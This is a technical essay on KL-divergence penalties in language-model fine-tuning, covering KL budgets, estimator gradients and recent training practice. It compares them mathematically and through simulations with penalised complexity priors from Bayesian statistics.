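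In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert says that developers have mostly returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty. Controllers, which adjust β during training, still appear where the reward scale is unknown. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes its reward from the log-ratio between a trained teacher and the teacher's reference model. By the tilting formula, this ratio is the teacher's reward divided by the teacher's β, plus a constant, and nobody can observe the reward and β separately. The paper concludes that no single coefficient can suit every teacher-student pair, and adjusts the coefficient during training according to the size and sign of the reward signal.

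### KL budgets

A developer can also set a limit K on the KL divergence and maximise expected reward within it. The standard method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, a price for exceeding the limit:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\beta\ge 0}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\bigl(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-K\bigr).$$

In practice, one would raise β while the divergence exceeds K and lower it, though never below zero, while the divergence is under K. If β is fixed, the term βK is constant, and dropping it leaves the usual penalised objective. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the KL penalty as a relaxed form of this constraint.

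In the two-outcome task, a budget of 0.51 nats allows a success probability of 0.5, and the multiplier is 0.455. At that point, another hundredth of a nat would raise the success probability by about 0.0046. A budget of 1.76 nats allows a success probability of 0.9 and lowers the multiplier to 0.228. So a budget fixes the distance and lets the multiplier vary, while a fixed β does the reverse. A budget on the average over prompts still allows a very large change on a few of them.

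*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies a KL budget to each update. It weights sampled responses by an exponential of their reward and sets the sharpness of the weighting so that the KL divergence of the weighted distribution from the current policy equals a fixed number of nats. When a few responses score far above the rest, the weights concentrate on them quickly as sharpness increases, so the budget requires a lower sharpness. Because the budget is measured from the current policy at each update, it does not limit the total distance from π0. To control that distance, the paper uses an ordinary KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1 in almost all applications.

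Lee and colleagues adjust the penalty strength β for each training example in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the tilting formula to train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, they estimate whether a slightly smaller or larger β would separate the two responses more clearly, and move β in that direction. Their method did better on chatbot benchmarks than DPO with a fixed β, which suggests that a single β does not suit every example.

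### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers keep β fixed and move the reference policy. As Lambert notes, the reference can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* analyses a sequence of rounds in which the best policy from one round becomes the reference for the next. After m rounds with the same reward,

$$\pi_m(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{m\,r(y)/\beta},$$

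which is what a single round with coefficient β/m would give. In the table above, four rounds at β = 1 take the success probability from 0.1 to 0.86, exactly as one round at β = 0.25 does. Each reset therefore weakens the tie to the original model, although the stated β never changes.

Lee and colleagues object to resetting the reference on a fixed schedule because doing so may permit more KL divergence than the improvement requires. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the fixed reference with a moving average that gradually follows the policy. Both techniques can keep training stable, but neither suits developers who want to stay close to π0 because they have examined that model and trust it.

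### Sampled estimates and their gradients

Besides the simple log-ratio described earlier, training code often uses two other estimates of the KL divergence. For a response y drawn from π, let ℓ = ln(π(y)/π0(y)). The three estimates are

$$K_1=\ell,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad K_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell.$$

K1 and K3 both average to the true KL divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample, so many developers prefer it. K2's average differs from the true KL divergence but is close to it when the policies are similar.

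An accurate estimate of the KL divergence can still give an inaccurate gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. Changing π alters both the estimate for each response and how often that response occurs. If developers add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it automatically, the gradient reflects only the change in the estimates. Subtracting the estimate from the reward as a plain number accounts only for the change in how often responses occur.

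The two-outcome task shows how much this matters. With the reference policy at 0.1 and the current policy at 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.51 nats, and its true gradient with respect to the success probability is 2.20:

| Estimate | Average value | Average gradient, used in the loss | Average gradient, used in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.51 | 0 | 2.20 |
| K2 | 0.73 | 2.20 | 1.12 |
| K3 | 0.51 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

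Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, prove the general results for estimates used in the loss. K1 gives no penalty on average, only noise. K2 gives the correct gradient even though its value is wrong. K3 gives the gradient of KL(π0‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction, and the best policy under that penalty is not π\*. They found these errors in several open-source projects and papers. They also show that summing separate losses for each token misses each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens.

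The practical effect depends on how far the policy is from the reference model. If the current policy succeeds with probability 0.11 instead of 0.5, the true gradient is 0.106 and K3 in the loss gives 0.102. Tang and Munos likewise saw little difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and it stayed close to its starting point. When they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it initially differed from greatly, the correct gradient reduced the KL divergence, but K3 in the loss made little progress.

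Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 more widely, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. K3 in the loss was stable, but K1 in the reward, whose gradient is correct, gave better models. With β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was higher by a relative 6% on average in mathematics and 19% in college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training problems did not cover. For Llama the gains were 16% and 4%.

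These experiments measured accuracy, not drift, but they affect any comparison between a KL penalty and one based on d, which uses KL(π‖π0). If the KL penalty were K3 in the loss, the two penalties would differ in the direction of the divergence as well as in shape, and nobody could tell which difference had caused the result.

Several papers modify or replace K3. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of K3 with the gradient of K2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 because the exponential in K3 becomes unstable when ℓ covers a whole response. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the slightly older policy that generated the response. This ratio equals one when the two policies coincide, but differentiating it supplies the missing part of the gradient for each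 token. The paper reports that the uncorrected version made training unstable by giving huge weights to tokens that had become much less likely than under the reference policy.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject. Its developers found that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results in domains such as mathematics. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large model for coding and agent tasks, removes the penalty from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Dymetman, two 2025 papers also advocate dropping it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

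*Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal, also uses no KL penalty. Lambert, who worked on it, reports that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. According to the paper, runs often collapsed after 300 steps, and the remedies were higher numerical precision in the output layer, more responses per prompt and more reliable infrastructure. The 9-billion-parameter model also improved outside its training tasks, from 72% to 93% on AIME mathematics competition problems. Dropping the penalty evidently doesn't have to damage other skills, at least where answers are easy to check.

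Lambert says that the Kimi K2 and K3 recipes also have no reference policy. He argues that the main danger in long agent tasks now is that the software that generates responses can differ slightly from the software that trains on them, and that responses may come from an older version of the policy. *GLM-5* ignores tokens whose probabilities under the training and generating software differ by more than a factor of two. The paper calls this bound β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient and does not keep the model near π0.

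Some evidence favours keeping a penalty even for checkable tasks. Shah and colleagues trained on responses from policies up to ten updates old, and runs that were unstable without a penalty became stable with β = 0.005 when the penalty used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. They add that earlier work closed the remaining performance gap between penalised and unpenalised training by regularly resetting the reference policy. Dymetman points to studies in which models trained on right-or-wrong rewards became more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than the original model when allowed many attempts.

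The developers who dropped the penalty mostly cite speed, reward and stability, and say little about whether the model still behaves like the reference policy elsewhere. *GLM-5* addresses one form of drift, the loss of skills from one training stage to the next. In a final stage, the model generates responses and earns a reward equal to the log-ratio of an earlier checkpoint's probability to its own. This reward is −K1 with the checkpoint as the reference, so this stage still minimises a KL divergence.

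## What the mathematics says when both are put on one scale

KL penalties and PC priors both start from KL(π‖π0), so algebra can show exactly where they differ. This comparison is a derivation, not experimental evidence, and it assumes that training finds the best policy for its objective, which real training only approximates. The simplest way to apply constant-rate penalisation to fine-tuning is a root-KL penalty, which subtracts λ times the distance d from the expected reward, whereas the usual method subtracts β times the KL divergence.

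### The cost of one more step

Because d = √(2 KL), the KL divergence equals d²/2. On the distance scale the two penalties are

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{\beta}{2}d^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda d.$$

The KL penalty has slope βd, and the root-KL penalty has slope λ. The first small step away from the reference policy therefore adds almost nothing to the KL penalty, and each later step of the same length adds more than the one before, while the root-KL penalty grows by the same amount with each step. The slopes are equal at d = λ/β, and the total penalties are equal at d = 2λ/β.

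The difference is easiest to see when a policy's outputs are points in space instead of text. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) shows that if the reference and trained policies are Gaussians with different means, the KL penalty is β/2 times the squared distance between the means, plus a constant. If both policies have the same spread, the constant is zero and d is the distance between the means. Statisticians have long used both shapes of penalty on model coefficients. As *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023) explains, a penalty on the absolute value, known as the LASSO, tends to set coefficients to exactly zero. The root-KL penalty has a sharp corner at the reference policy, like the LASSO's corner at zero, which accounts for much of what follows.

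Training code could apply a root-KL penalty as an ordinary KL penalty with coefficient λ/d, because the gradient of λd is λ/d times the gradient of the KL divergence. This coefficient falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. With λ = 2.3, it is 11.5 at d = 0.2 and 1.15 at d = 2. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used does the opposite, raising β when the policy has gone too far.

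A penalty on d, which is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, also needs a reliable estimate of d. The effective coefficient on the KL divergence becomes very large near the reference policy, so small errors in d have a large effect there. The simple log-ratio estimate of the KL divergence can even be negative, in which case it has no real square root.

### One tail statement, two priors

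An exponential prior on d gives the penalty λd. A half-normal prior, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, has a density proportional to e^{−βd²/2}, which gives the KL penalty. To compare them, suppose a developer sets both priors so that d exceeds 2 with probability 0.01. For the exponential prior, λ is then −ln(0.01)/2 ≈ 2.30. A half-normal has 1% of its probability beyond 2.576 times its scale, so the scale is 2/2.576 ≈ 0.776, and β = 1/0.776² ≈ 1.66.

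| | Exponential, λ = 2.30 | Half-normal, β = 1.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that d < 0.2 | 37% | 20% |
| Median of d | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Probability that d > 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Probability that d > 2 | 1% | 1% |
| Probability that d > 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.6 in 10 million |
| Penalty at d = 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Penalty at d = 2 | 4.61 | 3.32 |
| Penalty at d = 4 | 9.21 | 13.27 |

In the task where the reference policy succeeds with probability 0.1, a distance of 0.2 means raising that probability to about 0.165, and a distance of 2 means raising it to about 0.95. A distance of 4 is 8 nats, enough to always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 3,000 attempts. Compared with the KL penalty, the exponential prior penalises a distance of 0.2 much more and a distance of 4 much less.

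Statisticians have reason to prefer the heavier tail, since Gaussian tails did badly in the experiments that Simpson and colleagues ran. In their setting, the data are evidence about the truth, so it is a problem if the prior outweighs strong evidence. In fine-tuning, however, a strong pull away from the reference policy may come from an error in the reward, and then a penalty that keeps getting steeper is useful. Which tail is better seems to depend mainly on how much one trusts the reward.

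The tail statement set β here as easily as it set λ. A developer who prefers the shape of the ordinary penalty can still choose its strength by stating what distance would be surprising.

### Every penalty on overall KL shares one frontier

Changing the shape of the penalty does not make better policies available. The frontier, which is the highest expected reward possible at each KL divergence from the reference policy π0, stays the same. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a given prompt and KL budget exactly one policy is best, and that it is an exponential tilt of π0. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a solution of the same form when the budget applies to the average over prompts.

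If a policy π maximises expected reward minus a penalty f(KL) that increases with the KL divergence, then π lies on the frontier. Otherwise, some other policy would have higher expected reward with no more divergence. That policy would also score higher on the penalised objective, so π would not be the maximiser. This holds for any increasing f, so the penalty could be KL itself, its square or its square root.

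The penalty's shape only determines which point on the frontier a given setting selects. If a root-KL penalty with rate λ selects a policy at distance d, an ordinary KL penalty with β = λ/d selects the same policy. In the two-outcome task, for example, the best policy under a root-KL penalty with λ = 0.40 succeeds with probability 0.94 and lies at d = 1.97. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.203 gives the same policy.

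This matters even if a method does not reach the frontier exactly. Yang and colleagues show that if a policy within the budget has an expected reward ε below that of the best policy, its KL divergence from the best policy is at most ε/β, where β is the coefficient that would select the best policy. If β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the divergence is at most 0.01 nats.

Best-of-n sampling can come close to the frontier without a penalty. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Mroueh proves, under fairly mild conditions, that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 this bound is 1.84 nats, or d = 1.92. If rewards are Gaussian, the best of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.92 on the frontier at that distance.

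A root-KL penalty therefore cannot make a bad reward safer at a given distance from the reference model. The "last-resort hedge" objection in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies equally to the root-KL penalty. This result may not carry over to a real network trained for a limited time, because training may follow a different path under each penalty and stop at a different place. Only experiments can settle whether it does. The result also does not cover methods that penalise something other than one overall KL value.

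### Gaussian rewards: no movement or unlimited movement

The mapping from setting to distance matters because it can have a gap under a root-KL penalty. Suppose rewards under the reference policy are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Tilting with coefficient β raises the mean reward by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so d = σ/β, and the gain in reward is σd.

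No other policy at that distance can gain more. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) gives the general lemma behind this limit. Mroueh extends the limit to any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than Gaussian tails, where σ² is a bound on the tails instead of the variance. Mroueh also points out that a better training algorithm cannot exceed the limit.

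The two objectives are therefore

$$\sigma d-\frac{\beta}{2}d^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma d-\lambda d=(\sigma-\lambda)\,d.$$

With the KL penalty, the objective has its maximum at d = σ/β, so halving β doubles the distance from the reference policy. With the PC prior's penalty, the objective is a straight line in d. The best policy is the reference policy itself if λ is greater than σ, and is infinitely far away if λ is smaller. When σ = 1, for example, changing λ from 1.01 to 0.99 moves the best distance from zero to infinity, and no value of λ selects d = 1 or d = 2.

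If the penalty is proportional to a power of d between 1 and 2, the penalised objective has a maximum at a finite distance, but that distance becomes more sensitive to the coefficient as the power approaches 1. Halving the coefficient multiplies the distance by 4 for a d^1.5 penalty and by 1,024 for a d^1.1 penalty.

Real responses cannot supply ever higher rewards, so the policy would eventually stop moving away from the reference model. Still, experiments have found a roughly straight-line gain. Mroueh cites several in reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling where reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes the same pattern. Over the range where this pattern holds, the gain and the root-KL penalty are both straight lines in d, so the best policy lies at one end of the range.

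Heavier tails make the problem worse. If rewards under π0 follow an exponential distribution with mean c, the best possible gain grows in proportion to KL at large distances, and so faster than λd for every λ. A KL penalty still gives a finite optimum when β is greater than c. With c = 1 and β = 2, that optimum has twice the mean reward of π0, at a divergence of 0.31 nats.

This matters most when the reward is a proxy. Mroueh describes experiments in which the true reward rose at first and then fell as the policy drifted farther. A developer would like to stop near the peak. A KL penalty with the right β can stop the policy there, but no value of λ can if the proxy reward is linear in d.

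### Right-or-wrong rewards: a jump from 0.1 to 0.9

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has a ceiling, so the policy cannot run away. It can still jump. With a reference success probability of 0.1, moving to a success probability p is worthwhile only if the gain, p − 0.1, exceeds λd. In other words, λ must be less than the gain per unit of distance:

| New success probability p | d | Gain divided by d |
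|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.336 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.396 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 0.427 |
| 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.426 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.419 |

The ratio peaks at p = 0.9. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, give a proof that for a reference probability q other than one half, the peak is always at 1 − q. For q below one half, the critical rate is

$$\lambda_c=\sqrt{\frac{1-2q}{2\ln\frac{1-q}{q}}},$$

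which is 0.427 for q = 0.1. With λ = 0.43, the best policy is to change nothing. With λ = 0.42, it succeeds with probability 0.91. No value of λ makes 0.5 the best success probability, whereas a KL penalty does so with β = 0.455.

Training that improves the policy in small steps can miss the best policy. Close to the reference policy, the gain in mean reward per unit of distance equals the standard deviation of the reward, which is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. If λ is between 0.3 and 0.427, the penalty for a small step exceeds the gain, so the mean reward stays at 0.1, even though a policy with a mean reward above 0.9 would score better after the penalty. If λ is just below 0.3, training raises the mean reward to about 0.99. If λ is then increased, the mean reward falls gradually to about 0.66 as λ approaches 0.473, then drops back to 0.1.

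The gap is wider on a harder task. If the reference policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the best policy's success rate jumps to 0.999 when λ falls below 0.269, but small steps away from the reference only improve the objective when λ is below 0.032. A KL penalty has no such threshold, because a small enough step towards higher reward always adds more reward than penalty.

The jump occurs because the reward becomes more variable as successes become less rare, so further tilting has a larger effect. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen, 2019) studies the smallest σ² for which the Gaussian-style ceiling holds, and proves that for a right-or-wrong outcome it equals the actual variance only when success and failure are equally likely. For a success probability of 0.1, this σ² is 0.182, about twice the actual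 variance of 0.09, and its square root is the critical rate of 0.427.

If the reference policy succeeds at least half the time, the best policy changes smoothly with λ, but it is still sensitive to small changes in λ. For a reference policy that succeeds exactly half the time, lowering λ from 0.500 to 0.466 raises the best policy's success probability from 0.5 to 0.75.

### A separate distance for each prompt

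Training covers many prompts, and the usual KL penalty averages the divergence over them. There are two natural ways to introduce the square root:

$$\lambda\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}_x]}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}_x}\right],$$

where KL_x is the divergence on prompt x. The first is a function of one overall KL value, so it selects policies from the usual frontier. The second adds up the distances prompt by prompt, and does not.

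If the policy can change its behaviour on each prompt independently, the second penalty splits into a separate problem for each prompt, each with its own threshold. With Gaussian rewards, the policy does not move on prompts where the reward's standard deviation is below λ, and it moves without limit on the others. Under an ordinary KL penalty, it moves on every prompt, by a distance proportional to the reward's standard deviation on that prompt.

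Four prompts with right-or-wrong rewards show the difference. These settings give both policies a total KL divergence of about 2.6 nats over the four prompts:

| Reference success probability | With a KL penalty, β = 0.237 | With a root-KL penalty on each prompt, λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.985 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.9 |

The average success probability is 0.73 with the KL penalty and 0.70 with the per-prompt penalty. The KL penalty was certain to score higher, because it gives the best reward for a given average KL. It also moved the policy farther, with the four distances summing to 4.0 against 3.0. The per-prompt column shows the best policy, which small training steps might not reach, because 0.35 is above the 0.3 at which the second prompt would start to move.

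Arguably, a developer should want this, because the model's responses change only on prompts where the change gains enough reward. But the gain may look large because the reward model is wrong about a prompt, and the penalty does not get steeper as the responses move further from the reference model's. A real network also shares its weights across prompts, so it probably could not change its responses to a few prompts a lot while leaving most others unchanged. Prompts outside the training set would have no penalty of their own.

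If every token adds the same KL divergence, a root-KL penalty on whole responses is smaller per token for long responses than for short ones. At 0.001 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens has a KL divergence of 0.1 nats and d = 0.45, and one of 10,000 tokens has 10 nats and d = 4.5. The longer response's KL penalty is 100 times as large, but its root-KL penalty is only 10 times as large.

### Why a root-KL penalty is not yet a PC prior

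The exact zeros in the per-prompt example come from taking the single best policy. A prior behaves differently, so it may work much better or worse than the penalty with the same formula. Simpson and colleagues considered a regression with p coefficients, each with its own PC prior on its standard deviation. To keep the expected number of coefficients of noticeable size small under the prior, λ must grow roughly like p/ln p, but then even moderately large coefficients have almost no prior probability. They note the same difference for the LASSO, which is close to optimal as a penalty, while its Bayesian counterpart converges much more slowly.

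The two methods can also involve priors over different things. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading, π0 is a prior over responses. Replacing KL with its square root breaks this reading, because expected reward minus λd cannot be written as a constant minus the KL divergence to a fixed distribution.

A PC prior would instead describe which policies are plausible before anyone sees a reward. Some reinforcement learning methods do use priors over policies. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) keep a distribution over policy parameters and train with a bound that penalises its KL divergence from a prior over those parameters. Their tasks were continuous control problems rather than language tasks, and the divergence in their bound is between distributions over policies, not over responses.

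With many parameters, volume also matters. The exponential and half-normal shapes from the tail statement above both came from the judgement that a distance above 2 was a one-in-a-hundred surprise. If they are instead used as densities over 1,000 independent directions in which a policy could change, with d as the length of the change, the typical distance is about 434 under the exponential and about 25 under the half-normal.

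The multivariate PC prior corrects for volume, which adds another penalty, (n − 1) ln d, where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 1,000, going from d = 0.1 to d = 0.2 raises the constant-rate penalty by 0.23 and the volume penalty by 692, so λ would have almost no influence on a MAP estimate. An update-scale prior avoids this by putting the PC prior on a single number, the typical size of the weight update.

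Even in one dimension, the location of the prior's peak depends on the parameterisation. For the task with reference success probability 0.1, an exponential prior on the distance d with λ = 0.5, restricted to improvements, has its highest density over d at the reference policy. Networks usually represent probabilities through log-odds, and on that scale the same prior peaks at a success probability of about 0.28. A MAP estimate in log-odds would therefore move the policy away from the reference even without any reward signal.

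*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) points out that one can re-parameterise a model so that any chosen setting maximises the posterior. The root-KL penalty avoids this problem because d depends only on the two distributions. It is therefore a sensible penalty, but it does not give the MAP estimate under a PC prior in whatever coordinates the network happens to use. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) defines a MAP estimate that is the same in all coordinates by measuring density relative to the geometry of the distributions. For a single parameter near the reference policy, this gives approximately the root-KL penalty, but with many parameters the volume term remains.

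### What the tail statement leaves open

A developer with a prior on d still has to choose η, the number of nats of evidence that one unit of reward is worth. The log-posterior on the distance scale is then η times the expected reward, minus λd. Dividing by η gives the expected reward minus (λ/η)d, so the coefficient in the training objective is λ/η. The tail statement determines λ but not η.

If d exceeds 2 with probability 0.01, as before, then λ is 2.30. Suppose the reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. If η = 2, the coefficient is 1.15 and the policy does not move. If η = 3, the coefficient is 0.77 and the policy moves without limit. Under the half-normal prior with the same tail statement, the policy moves a distance of 1.2 when η = 2 and 1.8 when η = 3. The exchange rate therefore matters under both priors, but under the exponential it can determine whether the policy stays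 at the reference model or moves away without limit.

Statisticians have the same difficulty whenever they replace a likelihood with a loss. They call η the learning rate, but it is not the step size that machine-learning engineers mean by that term. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) argues that the data carry no direct information about η, so it cannot be given an ordinary Bayesian update. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) lists several other ways to set η, such as choosing it for robustness or to match the information the analyst expects to gain. It adds that a single η can give the right uncertainty for several parameters only under a special condition on the loss. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) proposes inferring η anyway, using a second set of observations to judge the predictions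 each value produces.

For a language model, the second set would have to come from a source more trustworthy than the reward model, such as new human ratings. Scoring more samples with the same reward model would not help, because it would add no new information about what people want. With enough trustworthy ratings, a developer could tune β directly.

A developer who can say which distance would be too large can more simply use it as a KL budget. Limiting the distance to U limits the KL divergence to U²/2, without needing λ or η. The best policy at that distance is the one either penalty would select if it could select a policy there. No event's probability can change by more than d/2, so a developer who wants no change above 0.2 on the measured prompts could set U = 0.4, which limits the KL divergence to 0.08 nats. That limit would still let a behaviour go from one response in 1,000 to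 about one in 30, so rare and dangerous behaviour would need a much tighter limit or a direct test.

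## What simulations and statisticians' criticism show about these priors

In a simulation, the statistician chooses the true value, generates data from it, and measures how far the prior pulls the estimate away from that value. Simpson and colleagues tested penalised complexity (PC) priors this way on simple models, and also applied them to real data, where nobody knows the true value.

### Seven unknown means

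The simplest test has seven unknown numbers, each measured once with a noise standard deviation of 1. The prior treats the numbers as draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so they are all zero under the base model, σ = 0. For a known σ, the best estimate multiplies each measurement by 1 − κ, where κ = 1/(1 + σ²). If σ = 1, every measurement shrinks by half. Since σ is unknown, the Bayesian estimate averages κ over the posterior.

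Simpson and colleagues measured the risk, the expected sum of the seven squared errors. Using the measurements themselves as the estimates gives a risk of 7 whatever the true values are. A good prior reduces the risk when the true values are small and does not increase it much when they are large.

Simpson and colleagues compared PC priors with U = 1 and U = 5, both with α = 0.01, to a half-Cauchy prior on σ, whose density falls only as 1/σ² in the tail. When σ exceeds 1, measurements shrink by less than half. The prior probability of this is 1% for U = 1, 40% for U = 5 and 50% for a half-Cauchy of scale 1. With U = 1, the risk rose above 7 when the true values were large. With U = 5, the risk was almost identical to the half-Cauchy's, differing slightly only for very large values. They conclude that the half-Cauchy's heavy tail matters less than having a positive, finite density at the base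 model.

This test shows that the exponential tail can be heavy enough, but that a badly chosen U can do harm. A user who picks U = 1 when the true values are around 5 would do better with no prior.

### Why Gaussian tails did badly

In their experiments, Simpson and colleagues report "huge differences" between exponential and Gaussian tails, but little difference between exponential and half-Cauchy tails. The Gaussian tails did badly when the data came from a moderately flexible model. They give no figures for this comparison, but the seven-means model shows how this can happen.

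Let r be the length of the vector of seven true values. Averaging over σ turns each prior on σ into a penalty on r. For large r, the leading terms are:

| Prior on σ | Penalty on r | Pull towards zero (slope) |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cauchy | 8 ln r | 8/r |
| Exponential with rate λ | 1.5 (λr)^{2/3} | λ^{2/3}/r^{1/3} |
| Half-normal, density ∝ e^{−βσ²/2} | √β r | √β |
| None, σ fixed | r²/(2σ²) | r/σ² |

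The pull fades as the true values grow under the half-Cauchy and exponential priors, but not under the half-normal. If the half-normal gives σ > 1 a probability of 0.01, as the PC prior with U = 1 does, the pull at large true values is √β = 2.58, which adds about 6.6 to the risk of 7, nearly doubling it. With U = 5, the pull is only 0.52 and adds about 0.27. A half-normal prior can therefore work well if its scale is large, but it then gives less probability to values of σ near zero. With U = 5, the probability that σ is below 0.2 is 8% under the half-normal and 17% under the exponential.

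This seems to be evidence against a quadratic penalty, and the last row of the table suggests that the ordinary KL penalty is worse than the half-normal. For Gaussian policies with the same spread, the KL penalty is quadratic in the shift, like the penalty with σ fixed. The root-KL penalty λd is linear, like the half-normal's, so it does not reproduce the gentle tail of a PC prior on σ. That tail comes from inferring σ from the data, which the root-KL penalty does not do. An update-scale prior would infer it.

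Some statisticians want even heavier tails, arguing that they protect the estimate when the prior is wrong. Simpson and colleagues reply that the theory behind this advice covers only simpler models. They also cite work in which half-Cauchy priors caused numerical problems and Cauchy-like priors produced unusually large coefficients in logistic regression.

### How heavy are the tails of the data?

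Simpson and colleagues also simulated data from Student-t distributions and tried to recover the degrees of freedom, ν. They generated 1,000 data sets for each combination of true ν (5, 10, 20 or 100, where 100 is nearly Gaussian) and sample size (100, 1,000 or 10,000 observations).

The PC prior assigned probability α to ν being below 10, and the simulations used seven values of α from 0.2 to 0.8. Across that range, λ changes by a factor of about 7. The simulations compared these priors to exponential priors on ν itself, with means of 5, 10, 20 and 100. On the distance scale, the exponential priors have zero density at the Gaussian.

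Changing α barely affected the results. The 95% intervals from the PC priors contained the true ν at least 90% of the time in every setting, and usually slightly more than 95% of the time. With the exponential priors and 100 observations, the estimates were essentially the same whether the true ν was 5 or 100. In several settings, the 95% intervals from the exponential priors never contained the true ν.

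For nearly Gaussian data, the exponential priors still dominated with 10,000 observations. The KL divergence from a Student-t to a Gaussian is approximately 3/(4ν²) per observation, so for ν = 100 it totals less than 0.8 nats over the whole sample. That is too little to outweigh an exponential prior with a mean of 5, which gives ν above 100 a probability of less than one in a billion.

The simulation is good evidence for putting enough probability near the base model. It doesn't help much in choosing between KL and its square root, because a half-normal prior on d would also have peaked at the Gaussian, and Simpson and colleagues did not include one.

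### Larynx cancer in Germany

In the disease-mapping application, the data outweighed the PC prior in one part of the model but not in another. The data cover 7,283 deaths among men from 1986 to 1990, an average of 13.4 per district. Simpson and colleagues set U to about 0.65 with α = 0.01, which implies that district effects have a standard deviation of about 0.2 on the log scale. Most districts would then have between 0.68 and 1.48 times the expected number of deaths.

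The base model for the district effects has no spatial pattern, and the prior gave a two-thirds probability that less than half of their variance was spatial. The posterior still concentrated on values where almost all of the variance was spatial. But the curve relating larynx cancer to lung cancer stayed close to its base model, a straight line, and was much straighter than in an earlier analysis of the same data. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the earlier priors caused overfitting. A separate check by two of them also supported a straight line, but because the true curve is unknown, it is hard to rule out that the new prior flattened a real bend.

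*An intuitive Bayesian spatial model for disease mapping that accounts for scaling* (2016), by some of the same researchers, applies PC priors to the same split of the variance into spatial and non-spatial parts. Simpson and colleagues cite its simulations, which compare the model with older formulations in which users often set the two variances separately and with little justification.

### When the choice of U matters

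Another reanalysis supports the claim that results are insensitive to λ. It examined the effect of mothers' smoking on wheezing in 537 Ohio children, recorded at ages 7 to 10. The flexibility parameters were the correlations between a child's four records. Simpson and colleagues tried λ = 0.1, which gives a probability of about 0.8 that a correlation is stronger than one half, and λ = 1, which lowers that probability to about 0.2. The estimated effect of smoking hardly changed. However, the prior was on the correlations, so one would expect the effect of smoking to be less sensitive to λ than the correlations themselves.

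The choice of U matters less with more data, because the evidence about σ grows with the number of measurements while the prior stays the same. Suppose the measured effects in the seven-means model have a mean square of 2. Noise accounts for 1, which suggests that σ is about 1. With 50 measurements instead of seven, the most probable σ is 0.83 for U = 1 and 0.96 for U = 5. With five measurements, it is 0 for U = 1 and 0.65 for U = 5. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge the same sensitivity to the prior when pooling a few medical studies.

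Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who devised the priors. Their simulations use much simpler models than those they recommend the priors for. They acknowledge this and explain that there is very little theory for realistic hierarchical models.

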